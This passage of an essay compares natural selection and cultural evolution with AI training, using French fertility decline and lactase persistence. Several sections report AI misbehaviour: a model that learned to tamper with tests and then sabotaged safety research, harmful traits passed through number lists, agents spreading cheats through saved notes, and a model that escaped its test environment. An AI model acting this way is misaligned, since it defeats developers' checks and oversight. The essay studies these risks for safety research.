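| Selection for inclusive fitness | Gradient descent on a loss or reward | Developers trying to build an AI that does what they intend |
| The inherited reward function | A standard inside the network for judging its own plans | The reward function used in training |
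| Learning during a lifetime | Whatever the network learns or works out while running | The training run |
| Fitness-to-reward gap | The network's internal standard differs from the training reward | The training reward differs from what the developers intend |
| Reward-to-wants gap | The network comes to pursue something other than its internal standard favours | The trained AI pursues something other than the reward |

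If selection is like the training run, the human case suggests that an AI may have the wrong aims even when its developers reward exactly the right thing. Yudkowsky makes this claim in *AGI Ruin*. If selection is instead like the researchers, people's lack of interest in inclusive fitness mainly shows that a reward function can differ from what its maker intended. In that case, evidence about whether an AI will want what its training rewarded has to come from human lifetimes and from experiments on trained networks.

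Byrnes expects people to build advanced AI by designing the learning algorithm themselves, because an automatic outer loop needs a lot of computation: it has to run an entire lifetime of learning to score each candidate. Even in the Hungry-Thirsty world, giving each of the 3,240 reward functions a single life of 75,000 steps takes 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues averaged over many lives. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, used a faster method. They calculated how small changes in the reward function would affect fitness and adjusted it to raise fitness. After more than 100 lifetimes, and within minutes of computing, they had a reward function nearly as good as the one from the exhaustive search. But a training run for a large language model costs too much for developers to repeat it thousands of times to compare reward functions.

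Researchers do get rewards wrong in the way this second comparison suggests. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward function for their version of the Hungry-Thirsty world, and 53% wrote one that failed to specify the task correctly. One participant awarded 0.5 points for each step that the creature was hungry but not thirsty, and at least as many when it was fed. When food and water were far apart, a creature that maximized these points would stay by the water and never eat. Most participants scored each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the points would add up over time.

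Dabney and Barto ran into a similar problem in a maze. They gave a creature a reward at each square equal to that square's value, correctly calculated to take into account how soon the creature could reach the goal from there. The creature found a loop of valuable squares and kept going round it instead of heading for the goal.

### Cheating on rewarded tasks

Both gaps appeared, one after the other, in an experiment on language models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where these methods worked. The developers wanted working programs, but they rewarded passing automatic tests. A program can pass by interfering with the tests, and the model learned to cheat.

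The model also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the programming tasks. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and tried to sabotage research on AI safety, although nobody had rewarded it for either. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

The researchers then changed the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour spread much less to other situations. Since the reward and the kind of cheating it reinforced were the same in both cases, the difference must have come from how the model interpreted what it was doing. Cheating against its developers' wishes may have strengthened a general tendency to act against them.

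This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever thinking produced an action. If that view is right, knowing the reward function is not enough to predict what goals a model will develop. The experiment shows that a gap between reward and goals can open during training, without any change of surroundings, and that the gap can be smaller when developers explain what a reward is for. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a gap, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked.

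Hubinger and colleagues' comparison may fit language models better as these models learn more outside training. A model can learn a new method from the text in its context without any change to its parameters, and some AI agents save notes to read in later tasks. Training is then the outer loop, because it shapes how the model learns from its context, and learning within a task is the inner loop. An agent that finds a way to pass a check without doing the work could write it down and use it again the next day. Its training rewards would not reflect this habit, so its developers would have to look for it in the notes.

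## Culture: the fall in French births before modern contraception

People also pick up habits and aims from one another, and some of these lead them to have fewer children. The best-known example is wanting a small family. French couples began having fewer children two centuries before the pill went on sale around 1960, and long before factories made cheap condoms, so new contraceptives cannot have started the decline.

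### French families after 1760

France held its first modern census in 1851, after births had been falling for decades, so historians had to use parish records from a few dozen villages to date the decline. Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, used family trees posted on the website Geni. To count each couple's children, Blanc kept only trees that show siblings as well as direct ancestors, which left 31,553 people. Such trees presumably overrepresent people with living descendants, but they agree closely with the censuses for the years that both cover.

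The average number of children per woman in France fell from about 4.5 to 3.5 in roughly forty years, starting around 1760. English women were still having almost six at the end of that period. The usual explanations for small families fit France badly. In 1750 its literacy rate was half that of England and Wales, most people lived in the countryside, and about half of all children died before the age of five.

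Couples mainly relied on withdrawal, a method known since biblical times. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "nature gets cheated even in the villages". People married only slightly later, and the gaps between births hardly changed, so births fell mainly because couples had their last child earlier.

Blanc attributes the fall in births to the Catholic Church losing much of its influence. The Church taught that withdrawal was a sin and that the purpose of marriage was to have children. In a historian's detailed study of wills in Provence, the share using secular language rose from 13% in the 1690s to more than 80% on the eve of the Revolution of 1789. Requests for masses for the dead also became much rarer.

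Blanc compared regions by the share of parish clergy who, in 1791, refused to swear the loyalty oath that the revolutionary government demanded. This share is a rough measure of how religious a district still was, and it closely matches attendance at Easter mass in 1966. For each département (an administrative area), Blanc found the year when married women's fertility dropped below half that of the Hutterites, a North American religious community that did not limit births. Fertility fell to that level about 8 to 12 years later, depending on the statistical model, where the share of refusals was ten percentage points higher. Literacy and the share of people living in towns hardly predicted the date.

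The family trees gave a similar result. People born where all the clergy refused the oath had about one more child than people born where none did, a difference as large as the national decline in its first forty years.

These patterns do not prove that the loss of faith reduced births. Something else could have caused both, and the oath came thirty years after births began to fall. Blanc has two good answers. Before 1760, people in districts whose clergy later refused the oath had about as many children as people elsewhere, so the difference appeared later. Blanc also compared people who were born in the same district but whose parents had come from other districts. Those whose parents came from places where all the clergy refused the oath had about 0.75 more children than those whose parents came from places where none did. Conditions in the district of birth cannot explain this gap, but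 the comparison covers only 1,438 people, and their parents may have brought other differences with them besides religion.

The link between religion and the date of the decline was about twice as strong where population density was one standard deviation above average. Blanc infers that many couples already wanted fewer children and that religious rules had held them back. If so, culture had been keeping births up, and they fell when it stopped. Secularization would then explain when families became smaller, but not why peasants wanted other things more than another child.

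The fall in births appears to have left the French with far fewer descendants. France had about 25 million people in 1750, and England had 5.5 million. Blanc calculates that if France's population had grown as fast as England's, there would now be more than 250 million French people. This is only a rough guide, because much else affected the two populations, and Blanc did not trace the descendants of large and small families separately.

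### How small families spread across Europe

The largest study of falling births in Europe is the Princeton European Fertility Project, which began in 1963 and covered more than 600 provinces. Its researchers wanted a measure that did not depend on how many women were married or how old they were, so they compared married women with Hutterites of the same ages:

marital fertility index = births to married women ÷ births the same women would have had at Hutterite rates

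Suppose a province has 1,000 wives in their late twenties and 1,000 in their late thirties, and that Hutterite wives of these ages average 0.5 and 0.4 births a year. At Hutterite rates, these wives would have 900 births a year. If they actually have 630, the index is 630/900, or 0.7.

Before the decline, the index averaged about 0.72 and ranged from 0.5 to nearly 1. The project dated the start of each province's decline to the first fall of 10%, because marital fertility never recovered after falling that far. By this measure, 53% of provinces began their decline between 1890 and 1920, according to *Two Statistical Problems in the Princeton Project on the European Fertility Transition* (Brown and Guinnane, 2003). These provinces differed greatly in economic development. The project's leaders concluded that economic change had played little part and that the practice of limiting births had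 spread from one community to another.

Spolaore and Wacziarg (2019), in *Fertility and Modernity*, give examples of cities with similar literacy rates whose declines began decades apart:

| City | Local language | Literacy in 1880 | Start of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liège | French | 59% | 1875 |
| Bruges | Dutch | 61% | 1905 |
| Barcelona | Catalan | 43% | 1865 |
| Bilbao | Basque | 46% | 1925 |

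Across Europe, births fell earlier in regions whose languages were closer to French, even when Spolaore and Wacziarg allowed for infant mortality, literacy, population density and urbanization. Catalan, for instance, is fairly close to French, while Basque is unrelated to it. Language probably matters because people learn about new customs from those they can talk to. Industry, unlike the fall in births, spread from England.

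New customs could also spread through the news. In 1877 the British authorities prosecuted Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh for selling a cheap handbook on contraception, and they cited French practice in their defence. The trial was more about whether couples had a right to choose the size of their families than about particular methods. Birth rates fell markedly in the following years in Britain, and also fell in other English-speaking countries where people had read about the trial.

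Brown and Guinnane object to the statistics behind the Princeton conclusion. In the project's German data, the average Prussian province had more than 900,000 people, so averaging hid the differences between rich and poor districts within it. The researchers also often compared provinces at a single date, although they wanted to explain change over time. Later studies of Prussia and Bavaria used much smaller districts and found that economic and social change played a clear role in the fall in births. Brown and Guinnane acknowledge that this does not show the project was wrong about other countries.

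### The economic explanation

Many economists and evolutionary anthropologists think families became smaller mainly because each child came to cost more. Where wages depend on education, parents can always spend more on a child's schooling, and a woman with a well-paid job gives up more income when she stays home with a baby. When fewer children die, couples also need fewer births to have the same number of surviving children.

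Shenk and colleagues (2013), in *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline*, tested this explanation against ones based on the risk of death and on the spread of small-family norms in rural Bangladesh, where births had recently fallen fast. Economic models best explained both how many children women had borne and how many had survived. The results also suggested that several causes had reinforced one another. The sample was 799 women married for at least five years, according to Phys.org's *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013). Women who had moved to cities and earned more had fewer children and were better educated.

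It is hard to say how much this counts against culture. Colleran (2016) points out in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that researchers usually treat education as an economic measure, but school also exposes girls to teachers and classmates with different ideas about family life. An effect of education on births could therefore be economic, cultural or both. The study also provides little evidence about how the custom of having small families began, because couples in Bangladesh were adopting it long after it had become normal in much of the world.

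Spolaore and Wacziarg combine the two explanations in a simple model of how many births, *f*, a couple chooses:

*f* = (*b* + *s*) / *c*, up to the biological maximum

Here *b* is the benefit of having children, *c* is how steeply the costs rise as the family grows, and *s* is the stigma attached to each birth the couple prevents. Suppose *c* is 1 and the biological maximum is 8 births:

| Benefit of children (*b*) | Stigma (*s*) | Births |
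|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

While the stigma is strong, couples have the maximum number of births even if children become less valuable to them. Once it weakens, births fall sharply and begin to respond to economic conditions. But weakening the stigma has no effect if children are so valuable that couples want the maximum anyway, as they would if *b* were 9. The model fits Blanc's finding that secularization mattered more in crowded areas, where another child may have been less welcome. If the model is right, the decline required both a weaker stigma and economic conditions in which couples wanted fewer children than the maximum.

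### How a custom that lowers fitness can spread

Natural selection works against people who stop at two children when they could raise five. In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, proposed an explanation for how this custom could still spread. People inherit genes only from their parents, but they also copy customs from teachers, neighbours and celebrities, whom Colleran calls "cultural parents". Reaching a prestigious position often takes years that could have gone into raising a family, but it makes a person visible to many potential imitators.

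Suppose 10% of adults follow a small-family custom and have two children each, while everyone else has four. If children copied only their parents, the share following the custom would fall to about 5% in the next generation. Now suppose that half of the children copy a teacher instead, and that 40% of teachers have small families because people who put off having children found it easier to train for the job. The custom's share in the next generation is then:

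0.5 × 5.3% + 0.5 × 40% ≈ 23%

The custom has more than doubled its share, even though its followers had half as many children as everyone else.

Selection has left people open to this because copying others is usually useful. Learning which mushrooms are safe by trial and error can be fatal, and even when mistakes are harmless, imitating someone successful saves time. But people often cannot tell which habits made that person successful, so they may copy having few children as well as working hard.

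Colleran reviews several mathematical models of this process. In one, a preference for contraception can spread despite strong selection against it, as long as people copy their peers often and are not too inclined to follow the majority. In another, parents teach their children to value education, the children spend more time learning from teachers, and small-family norms spread through the teachers. Most of the models assume that high-status people have fewer children, so they are better at explaining how the custom spreads than why those people adopted it.

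### Advice from mothers and friends

Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2007) propose in *Influences on communication about reproduction* that families became smaller partly because people had less contact with relatives. A woman's relatives share her genes, so selection may have inclined them to encourage her to have children when she can raise them well, whereas her friends and colleagues have no genetic interest in whether she does. When people move away to study or work, they hear less from relatives, and small-family norms can gradually become dominant.

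The researchers tested the first part of this idea on 379 women, most of them British. Each read a story in which a childless woman called Nicola asks an older woman, Barbara, whether to have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in half the stories and her friend in the others. Participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion.

In some stories, Nicola had a supportive husband and enough money. Participants who wrote as her mother had about twice the odds of favouring a baby as those who wrote as her friend, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another story, Nicola wanted a child with her dying husband and would have to raise it alone. Participants who wrote as her mother then had about a quarter of the odds of favouring a baby as those who wrote as her friend. The gap between mothers and friends differed significantly between the two situations, in the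 direction the researchers had predicted.

This is weak evidence for an inherited tendency. Of the 24 estimates that involved the relationship between the women, only this one was significant, and it appeared in the participants' own opinions but not in the advice they wrote. Role-play may also be a poor guide to what mothers tell their daughters at home. A social norm had a more general effect. When Nicola was single and planned to have a child without an acknowledged father, the odds of favouring a baby were 0.13 times those in the story of the dying husband.

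Newson and colleagues also built a model to show how a weak tendency could have large effects over time. Each young person learns partly from a relative and partly from someone unrelated. Relatives sometimes teach the high-fertility norm even if they do not follow it, and unrelated people sometimes do the same with the low-fertility norm. If these two biases are equally strong and we leave out natural selection, the model reduces to:

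change in *p* per generation = *B* × (*A* − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of people with the high-fertility norm, *A* is the share of influence that comes from relatives, and *B* is the strength of the biases. In the long run, *p* becomes equal to *A*. If the share of influence from relatives falls from 90% to 20%, the share of people with the high-fertility norm eventually falls from 90% to 20% too. Natural selection makes *p* somewhat higher than this.

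A weak bias works slowly, however. If the influence of relatives suddenly drops from 90% to 20% and *B* is 0.05, the share of people with the high-fertility norm falls from 90% to 86.5% in one generation and is still about 62% after ten. French families shrank by more than a fifth in about two generations, so a bias that weak could not have been the main cause. The timing also doesn't fit France, where births began to fall in a peasant society long before railways took people away from their relatives. The hypothesis may fit later declines better.

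### High birth rates among the Hutterites

Culture can also raise births. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist Protestant group who live in farming colonies and share their property, had such high birth rates that the Princeton researchers used them as a benchmark. Even before Europeans began to limit their families, the European index averaged 0.72, meaning that Hutterite wives had about 1.4 times as many births as European wives of the same ages. Religion is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because the length of breastfeeding also affects how soon a woman conceives again. A colony also shares the cost of raising children, which gives each couple less reason to stop having them.

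Colleran mentions Old Order Anabaptists, who include many of the Amish, as another group that often has large families within a low-fertility country, in this case the United States. Their isolation probably helps keep their families large, because children in a closed community have few outsiders to copy. In one model that Colleran reviews, norms cannot drive a decline in births where people seldom learn from their peers. In another, large families eventually take over if children reliably adopt their parents' preferences, but small families persist if children can easily pick up new ways of life.

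Hutterites came closer to maximizing fitness than most of their neighbours, but they had large families to follow their religion's teaching, not to spread their genes. The French who ignored the Church's teaching did not have inclusive fitness as a goal either, and neither did their devout grandparents. Culture had a large effect on behaviour in both cases, but neither case suggests that culture is why people lack that goal.

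### Is culture 100,000 times faster than genes?

Because people, unlike most animals, pass on some of what they learn, Pope has estimated how much faster culture can change than genes. He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. He also assumes that one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture:

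2 × 630 million = 1.26 billion updates per generation

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 = 126,000

Selection on genes makes one update in the same 20 years, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster.

The calculation treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better at accumulating information, but nobody has a good way to compare them. The share that survives is also a guess. If it were one part in 100 million, culture would be only about 13 times faster. The calculation also considers a single brain, whereas millions of people learn at once, and mostly the same things. The French decline is better evidence that culture can change quickly, since births fell by one child per woman within a lifetime. But the speed of cultural change doesn't determine whether births rise or fall, as the Hutterites show.

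Pope uses the estimate to argue against a "sharp left turn" in AI. In his view, human abilities took off because culture suddenly began to preserve what brains learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost at death. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, so he sees no comparable loss for AIs to overcome. He does think AI could improve very quickly in other ways, for example by helping with AI research.

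The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied that this history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals could already pass on what they had learned, through means such as imitation and parental teaching. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the nerve cells respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit asks why evolution did not make more use of these abilities if passing on more knowledge would have been so valuable.

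Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the appearance of ideas that could spread between brains and improve as they spread. Our ancestors might have had enough capacity to learn from one another long before they came across the right ideas. In that case, progress could have been sudden for a reason that Pope's calculation leaves out, and something similar could happen with AI. Kulveit's main conclusion is that nobody understands the role of culture well enough to draw firm lessons about AI from it, in either direction.

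One reader objected that imitation is a poor substitute for speech because it shows an animal how to do something but not why it works. This is a fair defence of Pope's broader point that language let knowledge accumulate. But it also implies that the kind of information people could pass on mattered, and the estimate of 100,000 measures only the amount.

Kulveit also doubts that AI training avoids wasting what models learn. If you explain something new to GPT-4, it can't use that information in a new conversation. AIs would therefore benefit from passing on what they learn, as people did.

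### AI models that learn from one another

Developers often train a model on text written by another model, or on its own revised answers. Pope considers this riskier than other ways of improving AI, because repeated rounds could lead a model away from human values. But he expects the risks to be manageable. Training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, so he thinks a small part of the data is unlikely to undo the model's good behaviour.

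In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found an exception. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a plain list, they trained another copy of the original model on the numbers. The share of the time that the copy named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to more than 60%. The same method passed on harmful tendencies from a model they had trained to misbehave.

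The trait generally did not pass between models that had started from different parameters. Adjusting a model to favor owls slightly changes many of its parameters, which also affects the numbers it writes. When a copy with the same starting parameters is trained to write similar numbers, gradient descent tends to push its parameters in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step cannot move such a copy away from the first model, whatever the text is about.

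This differs from Boyd and Richerson's account of culture. A French villager could learn to limit births from a stranger, but the trained model picked up the trait only from a closely related model, which is more like inheritance than culture. The process still resembles the copying of successful people in one important way, because the learner acquires something the lesson was not about.

AI agents that work together can also read each other's work, so they can copy each other in a way that is closer to how people do. If one agent cheats on a task and the others see that its work was accepted, they could adopt the cheat without discovering it through their own rewards, just as a couple could follow others in having fewer children without first working out the advantages.

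Rejecting the cheat would discourage agents that copied only what worked, but it might not discourage those that took a teammate's behaviour as a sign of what was normal, as people do when they follow the majority.

For cheating to evolve as human customs do, it would also have to outlast the group where it began and change as agents passed it on. It could last if agents left notes for their successors, or if developers trained a new model on records of the agents' work. A cheat that passed every check would be especially likely to survive, because developers usually keep records of successful work.

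AI training therefore has a partial counterpart to culture. Unlike natural selection, which could not stop French couples from listening to their neighbours, developers can control who learns from whom, for example by separating agents or deleting their notes. Removing suspicious text is less reliable, because a model can pick up another model's love of owls from lists that contain only numbers. A better safeguard against that kind of transmission may be to use a model with different starting parameters from the one being trained to write the training data.

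## Speed of change: milk drinking and falling birth rates

French births fell from about 4.5 children per woman to 3.5 in forty years, which is less than two generations. Natural selection could hardly have responded in that time. Over longer periods it has adapted people to new ways of life, and the best-studied example is the adaptation to drinking milk.

### Milk before the genes to digest it

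Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. In most of the world, people make little lactase after early childhood. If they drink milk as adults, the lactose reaches the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing pain, bloating and diarrhoea. Many Europeans carry a variant, a change to one letter of DNA, that keeps lactase production going for life. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) notes that this variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe, and that it would have been little help to anyone without fresh milk.

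*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) used 6,899 animal fat residues in prehistoric pottery from 554 sites to trace when people began using milk. Milk use was widespread from the beginning of farming, when almost no adult could digest lactose. The earliest known carrier of the gene variant that lets adults digest lactose lived around 4700 to 4600 BC. The variant became fairly common only by about 2000 BC, thousands of years after people began using milk.

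Evershed and colleagues found that the amount of milk fat in the pots, a sign of how much milk people used, predicted the variant's spread no better than assuming the same advantage everywhere. Lacking the variant does little harm today. Of about 20,000 British people without it, 92% mainly drank cow's milk, and the variant had no meaningful effect on how many children people had.

Evershed and colleagues suggest that the variant mattered mostly during famine and disease. Diarrhoea is unpleasant for a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving, and in a famine people may have had little left but fresh milk. Infections could have made the same symptoms more dangerous. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if selection rose and fell with swings in population size, a sign of famine, than if it stayed constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed the density of settlement,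 a sign of disease. Both measures are indirect, because the researchers inferred them from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. Sunlight also predicted the variant's spread better than constant selection did, which fits an older theory that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D in the north.

### How long a variant takes to spread

Suppose that a variant leaves 5% more copies per generation than the alternative version of the gene. The ratio of variant copies to other copies then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. If 1% of copies are the variant, the ratio starts at 1 to 99, and it has to reach 1 to 1 for the variant to make up half. The number of generations, *t*, is therefore:

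(1/99) × 1.05^*t* = 1

*t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

That is about 2,600 years at 28 years per generation, the figure Evershed and colleagues use. Their estimate of the lactase variant's advantage is lower, at 1.1% to 1.7% for all regions together. Their range for the British Isles is wide, 1% to 6.3%, because they had few ancient samples from there.

| Advantage per generation | Generations to rise from 1% to 50% | Years |
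|---|---|---|
| 0.86% | 537 | 15,000 |
| 1.7% | 273 | 7,600 |
| 5% | 94 | 2,600 |
| 6.3% | 75 | 2,100 |

The calculation treats each copy of the gene separately, but a person needs only one copy of the lactase variant to digest milk, as *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* explains. This slows the later part of the rise, because many of the remaining ordinary copies are in people who also carry the variant and benefit from it. If one copy is enough, a variant with a 5% advantage takes about 115 generations to make up half of all copies of the gene, and by then three quarters of people have at least one copy of the variant.

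The 0.86% in the table is a typical figure for recent human evolution. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, 2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for variants whose frequency kept rising or falling more than migration and chance could explain, and found 479 places in the genome, including the lactase gene, where selection had almost certainly acted. Outside a group of immune genes, the median advantage or disadvantage was 0.86%, and the largest was 4.3%. At the median rate, a rare variant would take longer to become the majority than farming has existed.

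A change in the environment can also reverse selection before it has finished. One variant that Akbari and colleagues tracked greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies. It rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, perhaps because it protected against some other disease, and has since fallen to about 3%.

Births fell extremely fast compared with these timescales. During the forty years of the French decline, a genetic variant with a 5% advantage would have risen from 1% of copies to 1.07%. Even if it had kept that advantage from 1760 until today, it would be below 2%. This comparison doesn't depend on Pope's much more uncertain estimate of how fast culture changes.

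### The breeder's equation and family size

However, 5% may be the wrong figure for genes that affect family size. A variant that made people have four children instead of two would have a 100% advantage, and could rise in frequency from 1% to 50% in fewer than seven generations. Nobody has found a variant with an effect close to that large. Many variants each seem to make a small difference to how many children people have, so calculating how the average changes is more useful than following a single gene.

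The breeder's equation, from the discussion of what genes can specify, gives the change per generation, *R*:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that offspring inherit. The selection differential, *S*, is the parents' average trait value, counting each parent once per child, minus the whole population's average.

Take ten couples. Two have no children, two have one, three have two, two have three and one has four. They have 18 children between them, an average of 1.8 per couple. But if we ask each of the 18 children how many children their parents had, the average answer is 48/18, or 2.67, because large families supply more of the children and childless couples supply none. *S* is therefore 2.67 − 1.8, or 0.87. If heritability is 0.2:

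*R* = 0.2 × 0.87 ≈ 0.17

The next generation would average about 1.97 children per couple, other things being equal. If *S* and *h*² stayed the same, selection would add one child per couple in about six generations, or 160 years. With a heritability of 0.1, it would take more than 300 years. So selection on family size could be much faster than selection on the lactase variant and still take at least four times as long to add one child per couple as the French average took to fall by one.

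The equation's accuracy depends on its estimate of heritability, which applies to a particular population at a particular time. Genetic variants that raised births before contraception, perhaps by increasing sexual desire, may make little difference now, while variants that make people want a baby may matter more because contraception lets people choose whether to have one. Children from large families can also want large families because they copy their parents' preferences, and that resemblance can disappear in a generation.

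### Selection on family size today

Genetic studies can test whether selection is acting now. Researchers add up the small effects of many genetic variants to make a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or years of education. They then check whether people with higher scores have more or fewer children. Jonathan Beauchamp's *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016) did this for Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, and found that people with higher scores for education had fewer children. Beauchamp calculated that selection was reducing education by about a month and a half per generation, which is tiny compared with the rise in schooling over the same period.

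*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) reports the same pattern in Iceland. Among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. People with higher scores started families later and had fewer children, even after the researchers accounted for how long they had stayed at school. This suggests that the variants affect more than schooling, perhaps including how far ahead people plan.

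A change of a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade is fast for evolution. According to Akbari and colleagues, the combination of variants that predicts body fat today shifted by about one standard deviation over the past ten thousand years, or a thousandth per decade on average. The Icelandic change is ten times as fast, but it covers only eighty years, and a score based on people in industrial societies may mean something different in other surroundings. Beauchamp likewise warns against projecting the American result beyond one generation.

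Both studies suggest that selection has started to respond to the new conditions, but neither found that it is making people care about inclusive fitness. The variants becoming rarer are associated with education and late parenthood. If the trend continued for centuries, people might start families earlier or want more children, but they would still not care how many copies of their genes exist.

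### Whether births will recover

If children of large families tend to have large families, their share of the population should grow and raise the average family size. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) adds this effect to United Nations population forecasts. The UN had assumed that birth rates in countries where they were low would settle around a long-term level. In Collins and Page's model, fertility rises instead, and the world's population grows larger than the UN expected.

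In *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014), Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist model how people adopt ways of life that affect family size, partly from their parents and partly from others. In their model, when a single low-fertility way of life spreads, some families resist it, and because they have more children, fertility eventually recovers. But their descendants can still adopt the next one, so fertility can stay low indefinitely if new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing quickly enough.

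In the breeder's equation, selection raises average family size by *R* per generation. If new customs and conditions lower it by *D* over the same period, the net change is *R* − *D*. In the example above, *R* was 0.17, so if *D* is 0.2, families keep getting slightly smaller even though selection favours larger ones in every generation.

Kolk and colleagues' condition makes their account the more convincing of the two, because the past two centuries have brought a long series of such changes, from mass schooling to the pill. Births in many rich countries have also fallen further since Collins and Page published their forecast. This decline is weak evidence against a process that takes generations, but it shows how easily *D* can exceed *R* for a while. Nobody has a good way to estimate future cultural change, which a forecast would need. Births could also recover through cultural change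 alone. After the Second World War, they rose sharply in many Western countries, much too fast for genes to be the reason.

### Whether speed is a separate cause

A simple model helps to separate speed from the other drivers. Suppose that changing surroundings move the best disposition away from the one people have by *k* units per generation, and that selection closes a fraction *c* of the gap in the same time. Then:

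next gap = (1 − *c*) × gap + *k*

The gap stops growing when selection closes as much of it each generation as the change adds, which happens when the gap equals *k*/*c*. If *k* is 1 and *c* is 2%, the gap settles at 50 units. If the surroundings change a hundred times more slowly, it settles at half a unit, too small to matter much. If the change stops, selection halves the remaining gap in about 34 generations, or nearly a thousand years.

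On this model, the speed of a change determines how large a mismatch becomes and how long it lasts, but something else has to cause the mismatch. Fast change can even leave people with more descendants. Vaccines and clean water cut child deaths within a few generations, and populations grew, because what parents wanted still matched what selection favoured. Roads became traps for mayflies because they looked like water to them, and this would have happened even if people had built roads slowly. Slower building would only have given selection more time to favour females that could tell roads from water.

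The divergence in behaviour still depends on the speed of change. If the conditions that led to small families had developed over fifty thousand years, selection would have had time to strengthen whatever made people want more children, and the shortfall would probably be much smaller. Fast cultural change could still have outpaced selection at times, but only for periods that were short compared with fifty thousand years.

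The divergence in motive is different because *c* may be close to zero. As long as people's other desires reliably led to descendants, selection had almost nothing to correct, so the gap would persist however slowly the surroundings changed. Our ancestors foraged for hundreds of thousands of years without acquiring inclusive fitness as a goal, and slower change in the modern era would presumably not have given people that goal.

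### How fast AI changes and how fast developers can correct it

AI developers do not have to wait generations, since a training run lasts weeks or months. Their main concern is whether models gain abilities faster than developers can find and correct faults.

By one measure, AI abilities have recently begun to change much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyze data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. METR, a research organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, published the analysis. The measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the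 typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

The jump may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Applying such a backlog would produce a steep fall in loss without a lasting change of pace. Loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning.

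Other evidence suggests a smaller acceleration. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the increase to AI helping with AI research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist doubts that explanation, because the pace of progress in OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to be the cause. On this view, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

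There is no comparable curve for how fast developers correct their models, but the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives some idea. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September over concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorized behaviour. The ability and the fault had apparently grown together, and OpenAI found the fault during testing, before release. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

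That correction came within two months, whereas the lactase variant took thousands of years to spread. Developers can also slow the change they need to keep up with, while natural selection could not slow the change in French customs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. In the model above, this means holding *k* down until *c* catches up.

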